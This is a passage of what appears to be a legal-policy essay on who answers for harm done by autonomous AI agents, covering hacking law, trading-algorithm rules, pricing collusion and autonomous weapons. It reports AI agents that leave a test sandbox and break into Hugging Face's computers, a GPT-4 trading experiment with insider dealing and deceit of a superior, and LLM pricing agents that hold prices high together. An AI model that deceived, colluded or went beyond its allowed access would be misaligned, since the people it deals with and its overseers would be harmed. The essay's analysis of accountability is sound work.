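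A trace can also be misread, but researchers have found ways to reduce this risk. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classifies an agent's intent from the reasoning just before it sends an email, without looking at the email, to keep a misleading email from affecting how the reasoning is interpreted. Its categories include "confused or mistaken". *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) points out that a false statement may come from ignorance, and that most tests do not first check whether the model can state the truth it later withholds. For the purchasing agent, this means checking whether it looked at rival prices and misremembered one, or never looked at any.

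*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a deeper objection. It discusses an experiment in which GPT-4, playing an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from a fictional superior. The experimenters supplied the role and the objective, so the result does not show that the model formed its own intent to deceive. It may have been continuing a story in which such a manager would lie. This is a fair criticism of claims about what models want, but it is less helpful to a company in court. A retailer also gives its purchasing agent a role and an objective, and if these lead the agent to lie to real suppliers, the retailer's choices helped cause the lies.

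Traces can be incomplete too. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the logs of its agents' activity around the Hugging Face attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned at the September hearing that in as little as 12 months models might develop a language humans cannot understand.

The best legal use of a trace may be to show what people knew. If a developer's monitoring system displayed an agent's plan to enter an outside company's computers, and an engineer saw it and let the test continue, a prosecutor would have evidence of the engineer's knowledge, which is stronger than an argument about the agent's state of mind. Such evidence depends on companies keeping usable audit trails.

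### Rewriting the statute

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the CFAA. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that their AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knows that its AI agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking, and a developer would be liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knows or should know that the agent can hack.

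The retailer would probably not be liable under the operator test, since it did not know that its purchasing agent would enter anyone's system. The developer could be at more risk, because leading developers test their models for hacking ability and so will usually know that it exists. The case would then depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. Leaving out the $3,000 check from the earlier worked example would be unreasonable, and under this bill it might also be a crime. OpenAI was both operator and developer in the Hugging Face case, so both tests would apply to it.

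As 葉 describes the operator test, it requires recklessness from the AI agent and knowledge from the operator, so a court would have to decide whether software had been reckless. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), written before the bill was introduced, describes a plan to make users liable for "reckless deployment", where the reckless party is a human. That version is easier to apply and fits better with Hawley's view that AI agents are "a product".

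The developer test is stricter than most criminal law. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and criminal offences based on negligence usually require a gross departure from normal care. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. American law has punished executives without proof of intent before. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, because he had the power to correct the problem and didn't. His fine was only $250, so imprisoning an executive whose engineers chose the wrong containment would be a much bigger step.

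LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommends changes to civil law. These include letting people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an AI agent commits a cyberattack, and imposing strict liability for serious physical injury or death. Under the first change, the supplier would no longer have to prove that a human committed a violation. The CLAIM Act would also make developers easier to sue, without changing criminal law.

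Soltes suggests that the simplest answer may be to hold individual managers responsible for the software they oversee, on the assumption that they will supervise it. Soltes acknowledges that checking every decision would cancel many of the promised savings. Managers could instead check only the dangerous steps, such as logging in to another company's system.

### Enforcement without intent

Regulators can avoid the mental element by using a law without one. Ohm proposes using the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The Commission has used this power for years against companies with poor data security, without having to show that they intended their customers' data to be stolen. The power would be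 an imperfect substitute for a hacking charge, because it exists to protect consumers and the Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, a claim that does not depend on what the AI agents intended. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the direct victim, has said that his company will not pursue legal action, so the state's case may matter more than any the company brings.

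California's law against blaming an AI's autonomy may help the state less than it seems. It bars a defendant from arguing that AI autonomously caused harm "to the plaintiff", but the plaintiff here is the state and the computers belonged to Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the law does not apply. Even if it does, OpenAI may still dispute foreseeability, which is central to the state's case. The law also does not help with claims that require intent, because it removes a defence but the plaintiff must still prove intent.

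Those who favour treating AI agents as tools have good reason to distrust the word "rogue". Cohen and colleagues mention critics who called the OpenAI attack "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI". People at OpenAI chose to run the test, removed the guardrails and trusted the sandbox, and calling the AI rogue draws attention away from those decisions. Hawley complained at the hearing that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then deny responsibility for it. The security writers Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted by Willison (2026), warn that letting businesses blame faulty AI would be "a massive handout".

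The best reply is that somebody or something entered Hugging Face's computers. If the AI agents' conduct does not count as an act, and no human performed one, then nobody committed the offence of unauthorised access, however careless the company was. The carelessness itself can be prosecuted only under a law that makes it a crime. The developer test in the Hawley-Murphy bill would be such a law, and it treats AI agents as both actors and tools, although Hawley insists they are products. Under the test, the AI agent does the hacking, and the developer is at fault for failing to take reasonable precautions.

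## Trading algorithms: duties on the firm that connects the machine

The Hawley-Murphy bill would hold developers responsible for missing safeguards. Financial regulators have imposed similar duties on trading firms since 2011, and a firm can breach them without anyone intending harm. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second, so nobody can approve each one. Regulators therefore require the firm that connects the program to the market to test, limit and monitor the program, and to be able to shut it off, even if someone else wrote the code.

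### The market access rules

Investors in the United States normally trade on a stock exchange through a broker that is a member. Some brokers used to let fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identity, without any checks. In November 2010, six months after a "flash crash" in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange and those that lend their access to others.

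The broker must have controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to duplicate another order. It must describe the controls in writing and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The broker generally can't leave the controls to the customer. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, it may hand over certain regulatory controls, but only to a customer that is itself a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account.

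The European Union's equivalent is Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, which has applied since January 2018. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective risk controls and to tell their regulator that they trade this way. *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details.

Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the price, value and number of orders. If a strategy runs more than a set number of times, the system must shut off automatically until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, which the standard calls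 "kill functionality".

A firm that buys its software from someone else remains "fully responsible" for meeting these obligations. A broker that lets a client trade through its systems must also pass the client's orders through its own controls, however good the client's controls are.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

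Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not tested the function again. When customers' orders arrived with the flag set, the missed server ran Power Peg and kept buying and selling after those orders were complete.

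The system turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

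Knight broke the market access rule by lacking adequate controls to catch a mistake like the technician's, not by the mistake itself. It did not compare the orders leaving the system with those coming in. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account passed it. Knight had no written procedure for a second technician to check the installation, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC dated the violation from July 2011, more than a year before the loss.

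The SEC found that Knight had acted "willfully", which in securities law means only that a person knows what they are doing, even if they don't know they are breaking a rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason than the penalty to improve their controls. A firm's own losses would be a weaker incentive in the case of the purchasing agent, whose misconduct saved the retailer money at the supplier's expense. A regulator would need larger penalties where the harm falls mainly on outsiders.

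Power Peg, unlike an AI agent, made no choices, but a limit on orders works the same way whether a program exceeds it because of an old bug or because it has worked out a new strategy. This is the main attraction of the market access rules as a model for regulating AI agents. Automatic limits also matter more than human monitoring because trading is so fast. Knight's system averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so an alert that took five seconds to arrive would have come after some 7,000 trades.

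### Coscia and the decoy program

Some trading offences require a mental element. For example, a 2010 American statute defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Michael Coscia was the first trader convicted under the statute, and his appeal produced the first guidance on it from a federal appeals court, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017).

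Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. In one example from the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), he offered five copper contracts at slightly more than the market price. His program then placed large orders to buy at rising prices, which made demand look strong, and somebody bought his five contracts. The program immediately placed orders to sell 184 contracts to push the price down so that he could buy five back more cheaply. It then cancelled the large orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

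Cancelling orders is not a crime, and Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of theirs. The prosecution had to prove that he meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Much of its evidence came from the program, whose designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or if somebody started to fill them, or once the small order had gone through. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders were filled but only 0.08% of his large ones.

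When investigators asked why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed." But his instructions to Park were a fairly complete record of his plan. The jury convicted him, the appeals court upheld the verdict, and he received a three-year prison sentence.

Prosecutors were less successful against Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer who had written software for another spoofer, Navinder Sarao. They dropped the case in 2019 after the jury failed to agree on a verdict. Someone who writes a tool for a customer may not share the customer's intentions, or even know about them.

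### Quoine and the price nobody expected

Courts may also have to decide what a program's owner knew, as in a case involving Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing orders on it. After a routine password change in April 2017, Quoine's trading program could no longer retrieve prices from elsewhere, and the orders on the exchange dwindled. The exchange's software then wrongly flagged two customers as at risk of not repaying their loans, and bought ether for them at the best price available. The only offers left came from a trading firm, B2C2, which wanted about 10 bitcoin for each ether.

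The normal rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, so the price was about 250 times too high. In 13 trades B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

The price came from Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director who had written its software. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback so that the program would always have a price to use if the exchange had too few orders. Quoine pleaded mistake, which depended on what B2C2 had known, but no human knew about the trades until they were over. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal therefore considered what Boonen had known when he wrote the program and what he had learned between then and the trades. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept such a price, and whether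 he had set out to exploit that. The majority accepted that he had not, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

Lord Mance, a British judge sitting on the court, dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". Boonen had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "major Quoine database breakdown", so he had recognised at once that something was wrong. Mance would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances, and would have let Quoine undo the trades.

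### When nobody wrote the strategy

The majority's test depended on the software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge at the Singapore International Commercial Court had compared such programs to a kitchen blender. He expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

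Suppose a fund trains a trading agent in a simulated market and rewards it for profit. The agent learns to move prices by placing large orders and cancelling them. Nobody asked it to place decoy orders, and no line of code says when to cancel, so a prosecutor would lack the kind of evidence that was strongest against Coscia. The trading records could still show the same lopsided pattern, but they would not identify a person who intended it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, has said that recklessness is not enough to establish spoofing.

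As with hacking, intent is easier to establish if someone notices the pattern and leaves the agent running, so firms have a reason not to look. But RTS 6 requires European trading firms to run automated surveillance for market manipulation and investigate what it finds, which helps produce the knowledge that an offence may require.

The Quoine majority's test would be hard to apply to the fund's agent, since no programmer chose its prices. Mance's test would still work, because it depends on how a reasonable trader would see the result. But it would make traders less sure that a completed deal was final, and they may already have made other deals that rely on it.

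Learning systems also make the testing rules harder to satisfy. RTS 6 requires a firm's testing methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". A firm can test Power Peg's counter and know that it works, but a language model may respond differently to the same market conditions, and no set of tests covers everything it might do. The firm must also record who made and who approved each material change to its software. If the model runs on a developer's servers, the developer could change it without telling the firm. A careful firm would insist on a fixed version and rely more on hard limits than on its test results.

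### High prices without an agreement

Price and size limits do not prevent every market problem. For example, several algorithms may each stay within their limits and still learn to keep prices high together.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with simulated companies that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each company's program keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable each price will be in the long run, given the prices that both companies charged in the last round. After each round it updates the relevant entry:

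new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

The researchers measured profit on a scale where 0% is what the companies would earn under ordinary competition and 100% is what they would earn acting as a single monopoly. The programs typically reached 70% to 90%. If each company would earn $100 under competition and $200 under a monopoly, a score of 85% means it earns $185.

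High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, as a cartel does to punish a member who cheats, and the first program lost money on its cut. Over the next few rounds, both returned to the old price.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which made the result easy to dismiss as a laboratory curiosity. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that language models are an important further test because they do not need so many rounds of learning and can work in many settings from ordinary written instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested them in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. In the original experiments, two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw the market's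 history and could leave notes for itself.

The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more. A manager might innocently write either. The agents kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war, and the results also held in auctions. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports another experiment, in which agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

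Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that similar behaviour can arise in financial trading. Yang (2025), in a commentary with the same title, describes the setting as an endlessly repeated version of a standard 1985 trading model. Q-learning programs receive private information about what an asset is worth. A program that trades heavily on its information moves the price and reveals that information, so the programs earn more as a group if they all trade less heavily.

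The programs learned to do this in two ways. In some markets, an unusual price movement set off aggressive trading by everyone, which punished whoever had traded too heavily. In others, without any punishment, programs that had been unlucky with an aggressive strategy stopped trying it, and because they all learned in the same flawed way, they all became cautious. The second mechanism is harder to police because nothing in it looks like a cartel enforcing its rules.

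Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, because colluding means having a secret agreement, and Dou and his co-authors themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Brown is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and the law mostly agrees with him, but the other traders lose money whether or not we call it collusion.

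The main American law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits a "contract, combination, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Two neighbouring petrol stations may watch each other's signs and charge the same high price for years, as long as each decides alone. Courts tolerate this partly because they can hardly order a business to ignore its competitor's prices. European law on price-fixing also requires an agreement or some form of coordination between companies. Software could make this tolerance more harmful by helping companies keep prices high in markets where people could not do so without talking. In a study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

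Antitrust law can still apply to people who agree on prices and use software to carry out the plan. In 2015 an American poster seller, David Topkins, pleaded guilty to doing this on Amazon's marketplace. Companies that feed confidential data into a shared pricing program also risk liability. The simulated vending businesses that formed the Bay Street Triumvirate exchanged messages, so a court might find an agreement if it attributed those messages to the companies. If the agents had only watched each other's prices, the court would have little evidence of an agreement.

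A duty to test might work better. Before releasing a pricing agent, a company could run it against copies of itself, measure the result on Calvano's scale, and change the agent's instructions or design if the score was too high. A simulated market is only a rough guide to a real one, though, and someone would have to set the threshold.

### Reading the code and registering its designers

In 2015 the CFTC proposed stricter rules for trading programs, called Regulation AT. Some firms would have had to register even if they traded only their own money. They would also have had to keep their source code where the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect it without a subpoena. Firms regarded the code as their most valuable secret and feared leaks. A 2016 revision required a subpoena or a special order from the commissioners, but critics still objected. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal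 and instead adopted short principles that let exchanges decide how to prevent and limit disruption.

Access to source code would have helped in a case like Coscia's, because his program set out when to cancel his decoy orders. It would reveal much less about a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. An AI agent's instructions, test results and logs would be more useful.

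The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers, took a different approach and regulated the designers. Since January 2017, people at its member firms who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying a stock-trading algorithm have had to register as securities traders and pass an exam. So have those who supervise this work day to day. The aim is to make sure that people who build trading strategies know the rules on manipulation.

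Registration works if the people who shape the strategy work for the broker. An engineer who trains a general-purpose model at an AI company does not have to register, even if that model later chooses a broker's trades. The broker can register the employee who writes the agent's instructions, but that person may have less influence over the strategy than the engineer does.

### What regulators say about AI agents

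Regulators have so far mostly applied their existing rules to AI agents. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user authorised, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms restrict what agents can do, track their actions and consider where a human should step in. These are much the same precautions that Knight lacked, but they are only suggestions and include no numerical limits.

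In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a trading model might learn that market crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also warned that models could collude or manipulate markets without their managers knowing. A price limit would offer little protection against a model that caused such harm through many ordinary-looking orders. In January 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began a review of AI in retail finance. The review includes agents acting for consumers, who have no compliance department to monitor the agents.

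### Why these rules work in finance

The market access rules depend on conditions that most AI agents do not meet.

In algorithmic trading, a licensed firm connects the machine to the market. A broker has capital, an address and a chief executive who signs a certificate, and it can lose its licence. A retailer does not need a licence to let software bargain with suppliers. A legislature could still apply to retailers the rule that a firm is fully responsible for the software it buys. A retailer would then have to test and limit its purchasing agent, and could not excuse itself by blaming the developer.

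Trading also goes through a small number of venues, which are an obvious place to put controls. An exchange can reject an order, halt trading or cancel some trades afterwards. In Quoine, a simple price limit would have blocked the offers at 250 times the market rate, and nobody would have needed to investigate what Boonen was thinking. The purchasing agent negotiates by email, so no exchange checks its messages.

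Finally, exchanges keep detailed records of every order, including those that traders cancel. Prosecutors used these records to calculate Coscia's success rate to a hundredth of a percentage point. The supplier, by contrast, has records only of its own side of the conversation.

Some AI agents pass through a comparable gateway, such as the restricted link out of OpenAI's test environment. A rule modelled on RTS 6 would have required that link to have preset limits, real-time alerts and an immediate cut-off, and OpenAI could have broken the rule before any agent reached Hugging Face. Such a rule would be much harder to apply to someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, because no broker, exchange or developer would stand between the agent and everyone else.

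## The laws of war: autonomous weapons and human responsibility

Like trading firms, armed forces use machines that act without a person approving each step. Some of their weapons find and attack targets by themselves, and nobody can undo a strike.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has some rules for weapons and others for people. Most states must review a new weapon before they use it, and treaties ban some weapons, such as blinding lasers, and restrict others. Combatants owe duties to civilians and to enemy soldiers who surrender, and courts can try them for war crimes. An autonomous weapon could come under either kind of rule because it is a manufactured object that chooses what to attack, which the law normally expects a person to do.

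States treat an autonomous weapon as an object. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), states that the law imposes obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". Countries that agree on little else accept this. The same rules cover AI agents that act through machinery and much simpler weapons, such as the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles.

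### The review and the attack

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The government seeking the weapon employs the reviewers and does not have to publish their findings.

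A reviewer can test how a bullet wounds people and expect the next million bullets to wound in the same way. But an autonomous weapon's behaviour depends on its surroundings and may change with a software update. Suppose an army has a drone that circles over an area, looks for military lorries and dives onto any it finds. In tests it recognises 95% of military lorries and mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for military ones. If the army launches enough drones to attack every lorry they identify as military, the results vary greatly from place to place.

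| | Military lorries present | Civilian lorries present | Military lorries hit | Civilian lorries hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 40 | 10 | 38 | 0.2 |
| Edge of a city | 40 | 2,000 | 38 | 40 |

In the desert, roughly one in 200 of the drone's strikes hits a civilian lorry, but near the city more than half do. A review could properly approve the drone because it has lawful uses, so the law also needs rules for whoever launches it.

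An attacker has three main duties. Distinction requires the attacker to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to check the target, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

These duties bind the people who plan or decide on an attack, and with an autonomous weapon they must make their judgements before launch. A pilot who sees children climbing onto a target lorry must call off the attack, but nobody can make that decision if an autonomous drone's camera is unwatched. The commander can partly compensate by limiting where the drone flies and for how long, because less will change in ten minutes than in six hours.

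### Why command responsibility fits badly

Suppose a commander sends autonomous drones over a desert to attack military lorries, and one of them dives onto a bus and kills thirty civilians. The International Criminal Court can convict someone of attacking civilians only if that person intentionally directed the attack at them, which this commander did not do. Additional Protocol I is somewhat broader because it covers "wilful" attacks. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted that word to include recklessness in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. On that reading, a commander who knew the drones' test results and still launched them near a city could be guilty, though the one who sent them over the desert probably would not be.

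The law tolerates honest mistakes by people too. A pilot who reasonably takes the bus for a troop carrier is not a war criminal.

Command responsibility looks more promising, because it does not require intent. Commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known about crimes committed by forces under their control and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control Japanese troops who murdered civilians in the Philippines.

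Yamashita's soldiers had committed crimes, but the drone has no duties and no guilty mind, so there is no crime for which its commander could share the blame. Vicarious liability for software has the same problem, because the software cannot itself commit a wrong. The commander's duty to punish does not fit a drone either, although a commander can ground the drones and report the fault. Command responsibility still applies to the people around the weapon. If an operator deliberately sends drones at civilian lorries and a general ignores it, the general is liable. To cover a case like that of the bus, states would have to create a separate offence, such as releasing a weapon without adequate control over it.

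### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

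Sparrow considers everyone who might be responsible for an attack that an autonomous weapon chose. The programmers may have warned that the system could choose badly, and the more it learns from experience, the less its choices reflect theirs. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the attack and could not have predicted it. The machine chose it, but Sparrow thinks nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but cannot bear full responsibility themselves. He argues that a just war requires somebody who can answer for the deaths, so it would be wrong to use these weapons.

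One reply is that the commander did choose to release a weapon whose behaviour was hard to predict. The political theorist Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that commanders already decide how much freedom soldiers have, and share responsibility for what soldiers do with it. They could answer for autonomous weapons in a similar way. This is convincing when the commander knows the weapon is unpredictable, but much less so if months of careful testing gave no sign of trouble, because the risk then looked small and reasonable.

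Another reply is that Sparrow's machine is very different from a drone that confuses a bus with a lorry, because the drone has no reasons for what it does and its mistake looks more like a defect. That was a good answer for a long time, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face are closer to Sparrow's example, because they chose a target that nobody had given them and worked out how to reach it. Such incidents also weaken the commander's excuse, since an army that puts a similar model in charge of a weapon can hardly say that nobody could have foreseen it departing from its orders.

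### Making the state pay

Under a rule dating from 1907, a state at war is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do. If its soldiers launch an autonomous drone, the state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the machine, even if no guilty individual has been identified.

Liability still requires a breach of the law. If the desert commander took every feasible precaution, the attack was arguably lawful, and the state owes the families of the bus passengers nothing. Enforcement is also weak. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it is slow. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of Congo $325 million for a war that had ended almost twenty years earlier.

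In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon may cause a serious violation of the law of armed conflict even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, which leaves no war crime to prosecute. She proposed making states strictly liable for such violations and requiring them to pay compensation. In a 2022 article, she argued that states should also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks.

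Her broader proposal would cover the bus. Like strict liability for companies, it would give armies a financial reason to take into account the harm that reasonable precautions do not prevent. The incentive may be weaker for a government, which pays with taxpayers' money and may value a military advantage more than almost any sum. War torts do not really answer Sparrow, who wanted a person to bear the blame. States would also have to agree to them, which looks unlikely given what has happened in Geneva.

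### The Geneva draft

The December 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system counts even if a human has set the parameters of its targets or if its users only want to destroy equipment.

The draft prohibits the use of such a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The amount of control therefore depends on the situation. A ship's gun that shoots at missiles over open sea needs less than a drone over a town. States should:

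- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command;
- limit its types of target, its area, the length of its mission and the number of attacks it can make;
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without a human;
- make sure that they can switch it off in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

The alternative in the last item matters because armies want autonomous weapons partly for use where the enemy jams radio signals, and an operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot switch it off.

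Under the draft, states, warring parties and individuals remain accountable for their decisions about these weapons, since accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States must also ensure individual accountability and investigate possible violations. This clearly rejects excuses like Air Canada's, but it does not help with the bus case, in which nobody made a decision the law condemns.

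The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats made many changes over about 15 hours. According to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of *Washington Post* reporting, the two countries' delegations had around ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The changes removed requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably and that states take ethics into account. They also removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

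The loss of the words "predictably" and "reliably" affects accountability as well as safety. A court can hold a commander responsible for foreseeable harm, and the less predictable a weapon is, the easier it is to argue that the harm from a particular strike was unforeseeable. Existing law still forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit, but a specific requirement of predictability and reliability would have been easier to apply.

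The final report defines the weapons by what they can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained in a session that neither the designers' purpose nor the main function matters. A system falls outside the definition if it attacks only a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked out, such as a particular formation. It falls within the definition if they name a category and the system decides which members of it to attack. A drone ordered to destroy "the convoy that left the depot at dawn" would therefore fall outside the definition, while one ordered to destroy "military lorries in this valley" would fall within it.

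Türkiye said on the record that it understood the language on control to create no new legal standard and not to require constant, direct human control. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed what was still missing, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. Both gaps are serious for weapons that learn or receive frequent updates.

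### What the Red Cross wanted to add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, asked for two additions before the September session. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It also proposed limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

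The first proposal rests on how hard it is to tell who is a lawful target. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering but not those who are fighting, and the two look much alike. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons, and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them.

It illustrates the second proposal with a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. Unlike a tank, the bus is a lawful target only while the soldiers are aboard, and they may get off while the weapon is on its way. The restriction would mainly prevent commanders from sending autonomous weapons after objects whose status can change within minutes. It would not have saved the passengers in the desert, because the drone was looking for military vehicles and made a mistake.

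These add to the law, whereas much of the experts' text restates duties attackers already have. The ICRC nevertheless considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took the same view of the weaker text the group adopted.

### The November 2026 conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that a bloc of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish within a year. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted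 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

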